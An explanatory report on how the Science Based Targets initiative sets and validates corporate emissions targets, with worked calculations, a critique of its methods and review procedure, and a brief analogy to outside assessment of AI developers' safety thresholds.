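# Third-party validation of corporate climate targets as a model for judging AI safety thresholds

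## What a climate-target validator does

Many companies set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions. A climate-target validator is an outside body that uses published criteria to decide whether such a target is ambitious enough. The best-known validator is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity in England and Wales, which now lists more than 12,000 companies with approved targets. AI developers also set limits for themselves on how dangerous a model may become before they must add safeguards or stop, and a similar outside body might judge those limits.

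### Origins and size

When the SBTi began, most large companies already had emissions targets. About 81% of the world's 500 largest had them in 2015, according to *This is Leadership*, a post announcing the initiative's goals by the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization. But a companion report, *Mind the Science*, examined 70 large listed emitters and found that only 28 had targets in line with the cuts that climate science called for.

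WRI had partnered a year earlier with three other organizations: CDP, which runs a disclosure system for companies' environmental data; the UN Global Compact, the United Nations' network for responsible business; and the conservation group WWF. SBTi's *About us* page lists a fifth founder, the We Mean Business Coalition. The partners announced the initiative in 2015 and hoped to sign up 100 companies that year and 250 by 2020. The partnership became a UK charity in 2023, according to WRI's *Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi)* page. The charity writes the criteria, and its wholly owned subsidiary, SBTi Services, reviews the targets.

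Growth far exceeded the founders' hopes. In its *Trend Tracker 2025*, the SBTi (2026) counted 1,106 companies with targets or commitments at the end of 2020. By the end of 2025, 9,764 companies had validated targets, 40% more than a year earlier. The total had passed 11,000 by June 2026, and the SBTi's public register, the *Target dashboard*, showed 12,162 that autumn.

Only 4,299 of the 9,764 were what the SBTi calls "corporates". The rest were financial institutions and small and medium-sized enterprises, and the smaller firms can use a simpler route. Coverage of big companies also varies by country. At the end of 2025, 70% of the companies in France's CAC 40 share index had validated targets, compared with 39% in the American S&P 500. Still, the first 10,000 companies accounted for more than 40% of global market value by the SBTi's own estimate, in an announcement carried by the Dutch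 news site Duurzaam Ondernemen as *Het momentum voor klimaatactie binnen het bedrijfsleven neemt toe* (2026).

### What a target contains

A science-based target is an emissions target that meets the SBTi's criteria for consistency with a global temperature goal. Companies divide their emissions into three scopes, which SBTi's *FAQs* take from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most of this work relies on. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from producing a supplier's steel to a customer's use of the finished product. A carmaker's largest source of emissions is the driving of the cars it has sold, so a target for its factories alone would leave out most of its emissions.

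SBTi's *Target Dashboard* lists a fairly full set of targets for 2 Sisters Food Group, a British food processor. The company commits to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% from a 2023 base year by its 2030 financial year, and most of its scope 3 emissions by the same percentage. It has separate figures for emissions from land and agriculture. It also commits to cut emissions in all three scopes by 90% (72% for land and agriculture) and reach net zero by 2035.

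A company's percentage cut is measured against its emissions in a base year, so the target depends on the choice of year as well as the percentage. If a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2023, a 42% cut from that year would leave 58,000 tonnes. If it could instead measure from an earlier year in which it emitted 120,000 tonnes, the same percentage cut would leave 69,600. Companies therefore have an interest in choosing a year with high emissions. In Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, the SBTi (2026) tells them to use the most recent year with comprehensive data, unless that year misrepresents the business.

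Percentage targets can also measure different things. The Danish household-goods company &Tradition has an absolute target for scopes 1 and 2, but for scope 3 it promises a 55% cut per million kroner of value added. If its value added doubled over the period, it could meet that target while its total scope 3 emissions fell by only 10%. Many small firms promise only "to measure and reduce" their scope 3 emissions, without giving a figure.

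Under Version 1 of the SBTi's Corporate Net-Zero Standard, published in 2021 and later amended, a near-term target covers the next five to ten years. The Chancery Lane Project's *Near-Term Science-Based Target* (2024), a definition written for contracts, uses the same range. Under Version 2.0, which takes effect in February 2027, the period is five years. With a net-zero target, a company promises to cut nearly all its emissions by 2050 at the latest and to neutralize the rest by removing an equivalent amount of carbon from the atmosphere. Net-zero targets are optional, and only 2,325 companies had a validated one at the end of 2025.

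Cochrane (2026), who leads the customer experience function at SBTi Services, describes six steps to a validated target in *A beginner's guide to target validation*. A company registers, and SBTi Services checks that it is eligible. The company may then make a public "commitment", the SBTi's term for a promise to submit a target by a deadline. Next, it compiles an inventory of its emissions and develops its targets, then submits them. If SBTi Services approves the targets, the company announces them and reports its progress every year.

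A commitment is a promise to set a target. It specifies no emissions cuts, though it is easy to mistake for a target. The dashboard entry for 10x Genomics, an American biotechnology company, shows an active commitment from February 2026 but no base year or target year. 2 Sisters Food Group has a commitment dated December 2022 and targets dated January 2025, so for two years the public could see that it had promised to set a target but not what the target would be. The commitment step is optional, and small firms cannot use it.

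### Validation and verification

A climate-target validator judges whether a company's climate promise is strict enough, before the company has delivered anything. This judgment is easily confused with judging whether the company kept its promise, which depends on verification, a check that reported data or results are accurate.

A validator assesses a company's target and an auditor checks whether the company met it. Neither judgment can replace the other, because they can reach opposite results. Suppose one company promises a 42% cut in emissions and achieves 30%, while a competitor promises 10% and achieves 12%. A validator using criteria like the SBTi's might well approve the first target and reject the second. An auditor would fail the first company and pass the second, although the first had cut its emissions by far more.

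Cochrane similarly writes that validation tests a target against "an assumed future state", while verification confirms existing data, typically from a past period such as the base year. SBTi Services does the validation. In her account of the current process, verification is optional, and independent third parties carry it out before the company submits its target. The SBTi uses the terms more loosely on its *About us* page, where it describes the work of SBTi Services as "robust verification". In Version 2.0, however, the SBTi states that neither it nor any validation body it recognizes independently verifies the data that companies provide. A customer or investor who took "robust verification" literally would therefore wrongly think that the SBTi had checked the emissions figures.

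So even if the validator reasons correctly from a company's emissions inventory to a required cut, the approved target will be wrong if the inventory is wrong. Version 2.0 will reduce this risk by requiring larger companies, and medium-sized ones in rich countries, to have an independent auditor give at least limited assurance on their base-year data. Limited assurance involves less testing than "reasonable" assurance.

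The SBTi has a separate term, "achievement", for meeting a target. Its glossary defines this as completing the reductions and other actions stated in the target by the target year or earlier, regardless of how ambitious the target was (SBTi, 2024). To establish achievement, someone has to compare reliable figures for the base year and the target year with what the company promised. For its first decade, the SBTi mainly set criteria for targets and validated targets against them, rather than checking whether companies had met them. Francesco Starace, its chair, concedes in the foreword to Version 2.0 that "Commitment is not the hardest part. Delivery is." The new version adds an assessment at the end of each five-year target, though the company will still supply the evidence.

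### Which powers a company hands over

A company that submits its climate target to the SBTi lets an outsider decide something it could have decided itself. Political scientists and lawyers call this delegation, and they have studied it mostly among states. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats it as one of three dimensions of how law-like an institution is. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule specifies what they must, may or may not do. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

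Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone else. American antitrust law contains a vague prohibition and leaves courts to decide what it covers. Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition how strict the rules are and whether anyone complies. An institution can therefore delegate a great deal and still have weak rules or poor compliance, so validation and verification need separate attention however much authority the validator has.

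The SBTi combines low obligation with fairly high precision and moderate delegation. Obligation is low because setting a target is voluntary and, under Version 2.0, companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis". Abbott and colleagues class similar treaty language, which asks states only to "endeavor" to do something, as a weak obligation at best. Precision is fairly high because the criteria are numbered and the word "shall" marks each requirement. Delegation is real but limited, as the division of powers shows.

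| Matter | The SBTi or SBTi Services | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Checks eligibility and assigns a category | Decides whether to seek validation at all |
| Ambition | Writes the criteria and sets the minimum | Chooses among the permitted methods and may exceed the minimum |
| The decision on a target | Approves it, or returns it with feedback | Revises and resubmits if it wishes |
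| Emissions data | Specifies the accounting rules | Compiles the figures and answers for their accuracy |
| Delivery | Under Version 2.0, confirms that a transition plan exists and has the required parts | Designs the plan, pays for it and carries it out |
| Publicity | Publishes the target and its status, and sets rules for claims about it | Chooses a publication date within six months and reports progress each year |

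The company keeps more control than it gives to the validator. It runs its own factories and buys its own electricity, and its board stays accountable for the target. It also chooses the method for setting the target, which gives it some influence over how demanding the target is. The SBTi's *FAQs* urge companies not to default to the easiest target, which implies that some permitted methods are less demanding than others.

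The company does give away the power to say what counts as enough, and here the comparison with treaties needs adjusting. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a law article that builds on the three dimensions, points out that precision can indicate low delegation and gives this as a reason to study delegation separately. When the parties write the rules, the more detail they settle among themselves, the less they leave to the third party. At the SBTi, the third party writes the rules. Detailed criteria restrain the individual reviewer at SBTi Services but do little to restrain the SBTi, which can change them. In 2015 a target counted as science-based if it fitted a limit of 2°C of warming. Since July 2022, most companies setting new targets have had to meet 1.5°C. Companies can respond to public consultations on such changes, but they have no vote comparable to a state's consent to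 a treaty.

The SBTi cannot order a company to cut emissions, and it has no court to enforce its decisions. Its leverage is closer to that of the international agencies that, as Abbott and colleagues observe, can enforce norms by conferring or denying benefits. Here the benefit is a public listing that customers and investors recognize. A company that does not value the listing loses little by staying away, so the SBTi's authority depends on how much others value its approval.

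### The two judgments in AI

An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A safety threshold in that framework is the level of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The developer writes its own threshold, as a company writes its own emissions target, and someone must then make two judgments about it.

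A developer might set a threshold at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Someone must judge whether that threshold is strict enough or whether safeguards should begin at a lower level of help. Someone must also judge whether a particular model has crossed it. An expert could agree with the threshold but dispute the developer's reading of its test results, or accept the results but think the threshold far too lax.

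Judging how strict a safety threshold is corresponds closely to validation. Judging whether a particular model has crossed it is nearer to verification, because it depends on evidence about something that already exists, but the fit is looser. A climate target is a result to reach by a certain date, whereas crossing a safety threshold triggers a duty to add safeguards or stop. A company that misses its emissions target has therefore broken its promise, but a developer whose model crosses a threshold breaks its promise only if it then fails to carry out that duty. Whoever decides that the model is still below the threshold also decides that the developer doesn't have to do anything more.

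Vague wording makes this worse. Abbott and colleagues note that, without a strong third party, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern usually interpret and apply it themselves. They were writing about states, but the phrase "substantial help" gives a developer the same latitude. The developer would keep that latitude if an outside body approved the threshold's wording but never examined a model.

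## Writing criteria that a company's target can be tested against

To approve or reject a company's target, a reviewer at SBTi Services needs a minimum to compare it with. The goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C concerns the whole world's emissions, so the SBTi has to work out each company's minimum from it. This involves choices that other experts might make differently.

### From a temperature goal to a minimum cut

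The calculation starts with a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. In June 2026 the SBTi (2026) published draft methods and pathways for Version 2.0 for public comment. The scenarios behind them allow roughly 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050.

A budget limits total emissions but doesn't specify when they occur, so the SBTi also needs an emissions pathway, which gives a figure for each year. To build its main pathway, it started with 97 existing scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, then removed those that relied too heavily on particular solutions. For example, it rejected any scenario in which the world captures and stores more than 214 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, or gets more than 100 exajoules of energy from plant matter in any year. Eight scenarios remained.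 In the median pathway, greenhouse gas emissions from energy and industry fall from 42.5 billion tonnes in 2020 to 24.9 billion in 2030 and 7.2 billion in 2050.

The SBTi then divides these cuts among companies, mainly by two rules. Under contraction, companies cut their total emissions at a common rate. Under convergence, every company in an industry moves toward the same emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of cement, so companies with higher emissions per unit have to improve by more. Anyone with the rule and the company's figures can calculate the smallest cut that will pass.

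### The Version 1 methods

The usual Version 1 method for scopes 1 and 2 was absolute contraction. Each year a company had to cut its emissions by 4.2% of their base-year level, so a company with a 2020 base year needed a 42% cut by 2030. The SBTi's new global pathway falls at almost the same rate, by 41% over those ten years.

Later base years complicate this. 2 Sisters Food Group promised a 42% cut from 2023 to 2030, but seven years at 4.2% is only 29.4%. The 42% matches ten years counted from 2020. Counted that way, a company with a 2025 base year would have to make the whole 42% cut in five years, or 8.4% a year. In April 2026 the SBTi changed the absolute contraction method to accommodate more recent base years. According to green.earth's *SBTi updates target-setting method to reflect new net-zero standard*, the change aligned the method with the direction proposed for Version 2.0.

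Companies in some heavy industries could instead use the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach, a convergence method. The SBTi already had pathways for steel, cement, basic chemicals, buildings, shipping and aviation. A steelmaker using the steel pathway sets its target in emissions per tonne of steel.

The rules for scope 3 were looser. *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that Version 1 required a near-term scope 3 target only if scope 3 made up more than 40% of a company's emissions. That target had to cover about two thirds of scope 3 emissions and could follow a "well below 2°C" pathway instead of a 1.5°C one. A company with 900,000 tonnes of scope 3 emissions could therefore leave about 300,000 tonnes outside its near-term target, although a long-term target had to cover 90% of scope 3 emissions.

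### A straight-line target for one company

Version 2.0 keeps contraction but draws the line from the company's current emissions to its net-zero year. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes in scope 1 in 2026 and has to reach 10,000 by 2050. The draft methods document gives this formula for the yearly cut:

yearly cut = (base-year emissions − net-zero-year emissions) ÷ years between them

The company has to cut 90,000 tonnes in 24 years, or 3,750 tonnes a year. After five years it must have cut 18,750 tonnes, so its 2031 target is 81,250 tonnes.

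The formula is right, but most companies could not use the 10,000-tonne end point. For general operations, manufacturing and services, the SBTi draft assumes that scope 1 emissions fall to zero by 2050. The yearly cut is then 4,167 tonnes and the 2031 target is 79,167 tonnes. The 81,250 figure would apply only if a company's activity has its own pathway and that pathway leaves 10% of emissions in 2050. The SBTi calls these emissions "residual", meaning that no feasible measure can remove them.

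The end date affects the required cut more than the end point does. The formula uses 2050 or the company's own net-zero year, whichever comes first. If the company promised to reach zero by 2040, it would have to cut 7,143 tonnes a year and reach 64,286 tonnes by 2031. The SBTi recommends that companies in rich countries set net-zero targets for well before 2050, but following this advice makes a company's five-year target much harder to pass. A company that sets no net-zero target gets the 2050 date by default.

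### An intensity target for a growing company

Now suppose the same company makes 200,000 tonnes of product in 2026, so that it emits 0.5 tonnes of greenhouse gases per tonne of product. It expects output to grow by 30% to 260,000 tonnes in 2031. With the straight-line target its emissions must still fall to 81,250, which means cutting emissions per tonne by 37.5%. An intensity target treats growth differently:

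target intensity = (company's current intensity − industry's 2050 intensity) × P × M + industry's 2050 intensity

P is the fraction of the industry's improvement that still lies ahead in the target year. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 in 2050. M is the company's current market share divided by its expected share in the target year, so it is below 1 if the company expects to gain market share. The SBTi caps M at 1 so that a company that loses market share doesn't get an easier target.

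If the industry must reach 0.05 tonnes per tonne by 2050 and improves in a straight line, P is 19/24, or 0.79, in 2031. The result for the company depends on whether it grows alone or with its industry.

| Target type and growth | Allowed emissions per tonne of product | Allowed emissions in 2031 | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to 10,000 tonnes, company grows 30% | 0.313 | 81,250 | −19% |
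| Intensity, company grows 30% in a flat industry | 0.324 | 84,250 | −16% |
| Intensity, company and industry both grow 30% | 0.406 | 105,625 | +6% |

When only the company grows, M falls to 0.77 and cancels most of the advantage. The company has taken sales from competitors, whose emissions should drop as they produce less. When the whole industry grows, M stays at 1 and the company may emit more than it does today. A properly built pathway should offset expected growth by requiring intensity to fall faster, which the example leaves out for simplicity. But if the industry grows more than the pathway assumed, every company in it can meet its target while the industry exceeds its budget.

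The SBTi leaves M out for purchased goods. A builder with an intensity target for cement can therefore double its purchases and still meet the target if emissions per tonne are low enough.

Because the formula is public, anyone can check the draft's calculations, and its worked example for a cement producer contains an error. The example multiplies 0.667 by 0.813 and 1.00, adds 0.033 and gets 0.613 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, but the correct answer is 0.575. The company would therefore have to cut its emissions intensity by about 18%, not the 12.5% given in the draft.

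### Targets based on closing equipment

A blast furnace runs for decades and then shuts, so a steelmaker's emissions tend to fall in large steps. Version 2.0 adds a third scope 1 option for such companies, the asset transition target. The company lists its equipment and schedules a date to close or clean up each item. Under one form of the method, that date is whichever comes first: the end of the equipment's working life, a phase-out date in the SBTi's pathway or the company's net-zero year. Under another, the company chooses its own timetable but must keep its total emissions before reaching net zero within a carbon budget.

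The SBTi draft applies the phase-out method to an imaginary steelmaker that emits 8.2 million tonnes a year. None of its main steelmaking equipment has to close before 2033, so its target for 2030 is a cut of only 1.7%, while a straight line to zero in 2050 would require 20%. Most of that 1.7% comes from an addition error. The draft lists the equipment's emissions as 8.0 million tonnes in one table and 7.9 million in another, and with the sum corrected the cut is about 0.4%.

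The closure plan could still be better for the climate. If the company shuts its equipment on schedule in 2033, 2038 and 2040 and replaces it with plants that emit nothing, steelmaking would add about 87.5 million tonnes after 2025, compared with 100 million under the straight line. But the benefit depends entirely on closures after 2030, and the five-year target can barely be used to tell whether the company is on course. Version 2.0 partly addresses this by requiring such companies to publish a transition plan when their targets are validated and to set a long-term scope 1 target as well.

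Another of the draft's examples has the opposite problem. A company with its own power stations gets a target of a 30% cut by 2030, which looks demanding, but almost all of the cut comes from three coal-fired generators it already planned to retire in 2028. The company could pass without changing its plans, as long as it doesn't replace the generators with new coal plants.

### Company categories and the remaining choices

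How much of this applies to a company depends on its size and country. The SBTi's list of Version 2.0 criteria (2026) puts a company in Category A, wherever it is based, if it has a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 full-time employees. In high-income countries, Category A also includes companies that emit at least 10,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2, or that meet two of three lower tests: a €25 million balance sheet, a €50 million turnover and 250 employees. All other companies are in Category B. A company's country is where its ultimate parent company is incorporated, and the figures are for the whole group.

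The 100,000-tonne company would be in Category A if its parent were German, however few people it employed. If its parent were Indian and the group had 900 employees and a turnover of €400 million, it would be in Category B. It would then need targets for scopes 1 and 2 but not scope 3, and no auditor would have to check its base-year data. The SBTi presents the lighter rules as a way to accommodate small companies and lower-income countries, but a few heavy emitters could benefit too.

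For scope 2, a company can promise to cut its emissions or to raise the share of its electricity that comes from low-carbon sources, including nuclear power. In the draft methods document's example, a company gets 20% of its electricity from such sources in 2025 and must reach 100% by 2040, so a straight line between the two puts its 2030 target at 46.7%. Version 1 was much stricter with late starters. According to Hans and Mooldijk, it required companies that chose a renewable electricity target to reach 80% by 2025 and 100% by 2030.

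A percentage target also has the same weakness as an intensity target. If the company doubled its electricity use by 2030 while meeting its 46.7% target, it would buy a third more high-carbon electricity than before. Version 2.0 guards against this by requiring an emissions target from Category A companies that expect their electricity use to grow by more than 20% a year. But doubling in five years requires growth of only about 15% a year, so the rule would not apply to this company.

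The biggest increase in choice is in scope 3. A Category A company must in principle cover every category of value-chain emissions that makes up at least 5% of its scope 3 total, though it may leave out commuting and some activities it cannot influence. It can then choose among three kinds of target:

- a cut in total scope 3 emissions along a straight line to a residual level of about 10% or less by 2050;
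- a minimum share of direct suppliers or customers that are "in transition" or already aligned with net zero;
- separate targets for particular categories or activities, such as buying cleaner steel or selling more low-carbon products.

The options for scope 3 targets can require very different things of similar companies. One carmaker might promise to cut its total scope 3 emissions and another to buy from suppliers that have climate targets. A company can ask for an exception for the emissions from customers using its products if it shows that none of these options can reasonably apply. It must then set a long-term target for those emissions and publish a plan with interim milestones. Hans and Mooldijk worry that some companies will use this exception to keep their products' emissions out of their near-term targets.

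Hans and Mooldijk present Version 2.0's optional net-zero target as a retreat, since the earlier Net-Zero Standard required one. The SBTi replies in a footnote that the change is consistent with its previous approach, because Version 2.0 also replaces the separate Near-Term Criteria, which already let companies set only near-term targets. Both are right about the documents they compare. The practical change is smaller than it first appears, but meeting the Net-Zero Standard no longer shows that a company has promised to reach net zero.

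### How far the pass mark is "science-based"

Natural science supports the first part of the calculation well. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a temperature limit implies a carbon budget, and researchers can test whether a pathway stays within it. The main objection to the name "science-based" concerns the next part, where the SBTi divides the budget among companies.

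Suppose two cement works produce the same amount of cement, but one emits 80,000 tonnes a year and the other 20,000. The budget allows them a million tonnes in total. If they divide it by current emissions, the dirtier plant gets 800,000 tonnes and the cleaner one 200,000. If they divide it by output, each gets 500,000. A third rule might give less to whichever owner can more easily afford new equipment. All three divisions add up to a million tonnes and have the same effect on the climate, so the choice between them depends on what one thinks is fair rather than on climate science.

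The SBTi mostly divides allowed emissions among companies according to their current emissions. The carbon-budget version of the asset method does this explicitly, by setting a company's share of its industry's budget equal to its share of the industry's emissions in the base year. Researchers in climate policy call this grandfathering. It is practical because a company that starts with old, dirty plants can't replace them all at once, and a target it has no hope of meeting may drive it away from the SBTi. But grandfathering gives the largest allowances to the companies that have done least. Convergence corrects for this only slowly, because companies don't have to reach the same intensity until 2050. The SBTi does recognize that equal percentage cuts can be hard on clean companies, and the draft offers an easier path to power companies whose emissions per unit of electricity are already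 very low.

Redrawing the line from current emissions raises a more technical problem, because it lets a company that missed its earlier cuts emit more in total. A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and cut steadily to 10,000 by 2050 would emit 1.65 million tonnes over the thirty years. If its emissions instead stayed flat until 2026 and it then followed a new line to the same end point, it would emit 1.92 million, or 16% more. The new line is steeper, at 3,750 tonnes a year instead of 3,000, but not steep enough to make up for the delay. The SBTi calls the new base year "a continuation, not a reset", but its draft states that the method sets targets regardless of a company's cumulative emissions since the start of the pathway.

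The same thing has happened globally. In the SBTi's pathway, world emissions from energy and industry fall by 22% between 2020 and 2025, but actual emissions rose. If companies now start their reductions from today's higher levels, they can all meet their targets and still exceed the emissions budget the pathway was designed to stay within. Because this objection is about arithmetic, it is harder for a body that calls its targets science-based to dismiss than an objection about fairness.

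The supplier option has the weakest scientific basis. For companies in advanced economies, at least 70% of suppliers, measured by spending or emissions, must be "in transition" or aligned with net zero by 2030. A supplier can count as in transition once it has a suitable near-term target, such as one validated by the SBTi. The SBTi draft states that this pathway does not come from a climate scenario. The SBTi started with the 32% of listed companies that had declared net-zero targets by early 2026 and fitted an S-shaped curve, of the kind that describes how new technologies spread. The curve reached 67% in 2030, and the SBTi chose 70%. The threshold is therefore a forecast of how many companies will set targets and includes no estimate of the emissions those targets will save. Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that supplier targets work.

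The SBTi makes a narrower claim for its targets than the name suggests. A footnote to Version 2.0 explains that alignment means "consistency with scientific reference trajectories" at the time a company sets its target. It does not mean that one company's target will be enough to bring the whole economy or even an industry to net zero, which depends on much that the company doesn't control. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects a single target to guarantee a temperature, but it doesn't answer the objection about fairness, since several ways of dividing the budget would be equally consistent with the same trajectory. It also doesn't justify the supplier pathway, which isn't based on a climate scenario. "Science-based" is a fair description of the global pathways, but the minimum for a particular company also depends on the SBTi's policy choices.

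The SBTi could defend those choices by arguing, as it does more generally, that companies in different industries and countries need different ways to cut emissions. But the choices make its approval less informative. Under Version 1, the SBTi validated the fast-fashion company Shein's 2030 and 2050 targets as consistent with 1.5°C, which put Shein in the same class as H&M. Hans and Mooldijk consider H&M's climate strategy substantially sounder, and they expect more cases like this under Version 2.0 because companies will have more ways to pass. A customer who wants to know which of two approved companies has the stronger target will have to look up the method each one used.

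## Reviewing a company's submission

To apply its criteria, SBTi Services needs a company's emissions figures, a proposed target and staff who can judge whether the target meets them. The SBTi's standard operating procedure describes how those staff work. *SBTの手続き* ("SBT procedures"), a slide guide from Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2025), summarizes the procedure as of November 2025, when the Version 1 criteria were still in force.

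### From registration to submission

Suppose a manufacturer with 3,000 employees wants approval for a near-term target. It registers in the online portal that SBTi Services has run since October 2024 and names up to ten contacts, including at least one executive responsible for building the target into the company's strategy. SBTi Services checks that the company is eligible and classes it as a corporate, a financial institution or a small or medium-sized enterprise. Any company that earns 5% or more of its revenue from investing, lending or insurance counts as a financial institution and has to meet separate criteria. SBTi Services keeps the registration private, and the manufacturer can still withdraw.

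The company fills in a submission form with its base-year emissions in each scope and the targets it proposes. It also describes how it expects to meet the targets and what changes it foresees in its business. If it uses an industry pathway, it uploads the SBTi's calculation tool with its own figures filled in. The company then pays and accepts the contract terms.

Reviewers use a checklist that companies can also read, SBTi Services' *SBTi Criteria Assessment Indicators*. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, it lists the minimum a company must do to meet each criterion and the documents that would prove it. A public checklist saves work for both sides, because a company can correct its mistakes before submitting. It also lets a company set the weakest target that will pass.

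### Screening and desk review

Under SBTi's *Target Validation Protocol* (2020), an administrative team screened each submission before any expert read it. The team rejected oil and gas companies, incomplete forms and targets with an invalid end year. It also rejected companies that had not surveyed their scope 3 emissions, or that had large scope 3 emissions but no target for them. Companies also failed if they planned to meet their targets with offsets (credits for emissions cuts made elsewhere) or "avoided emissions" (the savings a company claims when customers choose its product over a dirtier one). Companies that failed could make the recommended changes and resubmit immediately.

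SBTi Services now decides eligibility at registration, and the Japanese ministry describes a separate screening only for financial institutions. For the manufacturer, a lead reviewer checks completeness as part of the desk review. The reviewer reads the submission alongside the company's published sustainability and financial reports and any outside verification of its emissions. The reviewer then judges whether the information is accurate, whether the inventory leaves anything out and whether the company looks unusual compared with its competitors. The reviewer would have good reason to ask for an explanation if the manufacturer's annual report mentioned a foundry missing from its inventory, or if the manufacturer claimed a tenth of its rivals' emissions per tonne of product.

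The reviewer also tests whether the target requires enough further cuts. A corporate manual that the SBTi (2023) has since retired describes this as a test of "forward-looking ambition", which stops companies from presenting old cuts as new ones. Suppose the manufacturer emitted 100,000 tonnes in scope 1 in 2020 and promises a 42% cut by 2030, to 58,000 tonnes. Its latest inventory shows that it had already reached 60,000 tonnes in 2023, so it is promising to cut only 2,000 more. The reviewer draws a straight line from 60,000 tonnes in 2023 to net zero in 2050. If the manufacturer would still emit 10,000 tonnes at net zero, the line passes through about 47,000 tonnes in 2030, so the target of 58,000 fails.

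When something is unclear, the reviewer sends the company a query. The 2020 protocol separates queries from "non-compliances". A company that submitted an intensity target without its production figures would get a query, because it could supply them. A company with large scope 3 emissions and no scope 3 target would get a non-compliance, because no explanation could make its submission pass. Companies had to answer queries within two business days to be sure of a decision within 30. If a company still hadn't provided enough information after at least two queries, the SBTi could treat the submission as non-compliant.

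### The second reviewer and the decision

The lead reviewer discusses open questions with the company on a call. A peer reviewer then independently examines the submission and the lead reviewer's assessment. If problems remain, the company gets an interim report listing them and a chance to respond. The two reviewers must then agree on a recommendation. A "validator", a manager or senior staff member, makes the final decision.

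In 2020 the lead reviewer and the "appointed approver", who checked the lead reviewer's work, had to come from different partner organizations (CDP, the UN Global Compact, WRI or WWF). Once they agreed, they took the case to a weekly meeting of the whole validation team. Technical experts discussed any case the team could not settle, and a Steering Committee with one member from each partner made the final decision. The SBTi revised its policy for assigning reviewers in April 2023, and the current team is part of SBTi Services.

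| | 2020 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Approver from a different partner organization | Peer reviewer within SBTi Services |
| Final decision | Validation team, or the Steering Committee if others could not agree | Validator, a manager or senior colleague |
| Time allowed for larger companies | 30 business days | 40 to 60 business days |

Under the old rule, no single employer could pressure both reviewers to approve an important company. The reviewers were still not fully independent, because all four partners had an interest in the SBTi's growth. Under the present procedure, a third person also checks each submission, but all three answer to the same management. This should protect well against carelessness but less well against pressure from above.

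Cochrane reports that by January 2026 corporates waited an average of 47 days for a review result, less than half as long as in June 2024, and that SBTi Services was introducing a 30-day schedule. She adds that customer satisfaction has passed 80% and that the requirements remain as rigorous. Faster reviews and satisfied customers don't show that rigor was maintained, because a company that wants approval will probably be pleased to get it quickly. A better test would be to give a sample of approved targets to new reviewers, without telling them the original result, and count the disagreements. SBTi Services can already open a compliance review of an approved target after a random audit, and publishing the results of these reviews could provide some of this evidence.

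A company whose target is approved receives a validation statement and a report that summarizes its inventory and its results against each criterion. SBTi Services normally publishes the target on the dashboard about a month later. The company can ask for another date, but if the target isn't published within six months, the approval lapses and the target needs a new review.

### Refusals and appeals

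SBTi Services refuses a target if it fails any requirement, if questions remain open or if the company misses a reviewer's deadline. A refused company gets feedback and may resubmit as soon as it is ready. Under the 2020 protocol, the same reviewers handled the new submission whenever possible. This saved time, but the reviewers were then judging a target they had helped to correct.

SBTi's *The target validation process*, a page of answers for companies, says that the SBTi will email a refused company privately and will not announce the result. The dashboard lists commitments and approved targets, so nobody can use it to calculate how often SBTi Services refuses a target.

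Even a published approval rate would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on how resubmissions were counted. Suppose 100 companies submit targets and SBTi Services refuses 40 of them. All 40 resubmit, and 35 pass. The approval rate is then 60% for first attempts, 68% for all submissions and 95% for companies. The 95% might suggest lax reviewing, even though the reviewers had forced 35 companies to improve their submissions. An outsider would need both the first-attempt rate and the final rate for companies, and ideally the most common reasons for refusal.

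A company that disputes a refusal can complain, and the SBTi set up a Validation Council partly to deal with such cases. Under terms of reference that the SBTi (2024) published in March, the Council considers complaints and appeals about validation decisions when the first response is unsatisfactory. It also monitors whether commercial pressure affects decisions and approves the operating procedure, which then goes to the SBTi's trustees for adoption. The Council has at most five voting members, most of whom must know independent certification well. They decide by a 75% majority if they can't reach consensus.

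The Council looks better suited to supervising the procedure than to rehearing many cases. Members work five or six days a year and have to meet only once every six months. The SBTi's trustees appoint them, and SBTi staff prepare their papers and propose the agenda, although the chair must approve it. The Council's terms predate the opening of SBTi Services. The SBTi's *Complaints Procedure* (2025) sends complaints about that subsidiary to a separate procedure and doesn't mention the Council. Its deadlines, 45 business days for a full response and 60 for an appeal, apply to complaints about the parent charity, not to decisions on targets.

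Outsiders who think SBTi Services was wrong to approve a target can submit an allegation of non-compliance, which may lead to an investigation. But a campaign group usually has only the published target and whatever the company chooses to report, so it will find a wrongful approval much harder to prove than a refused company would find a wrongful refusal. The refused company knows its own data and has seen the reviewers' reasons.

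### The simpler route for small companies

Small companies can skip most of this process. In 2020 an independent company with fewer than 500 employees could choose between two ready-made targets for scopes 1 and 2: a 50% cut by 2030 from a 2018 base year, which the SBTi classed as consistent with 1.5°C, or a 30% cut, which it classed as "well below 2°C". If the company picked one and accepted the other terms of a standard letter, the SBTi treated its submission as valid.

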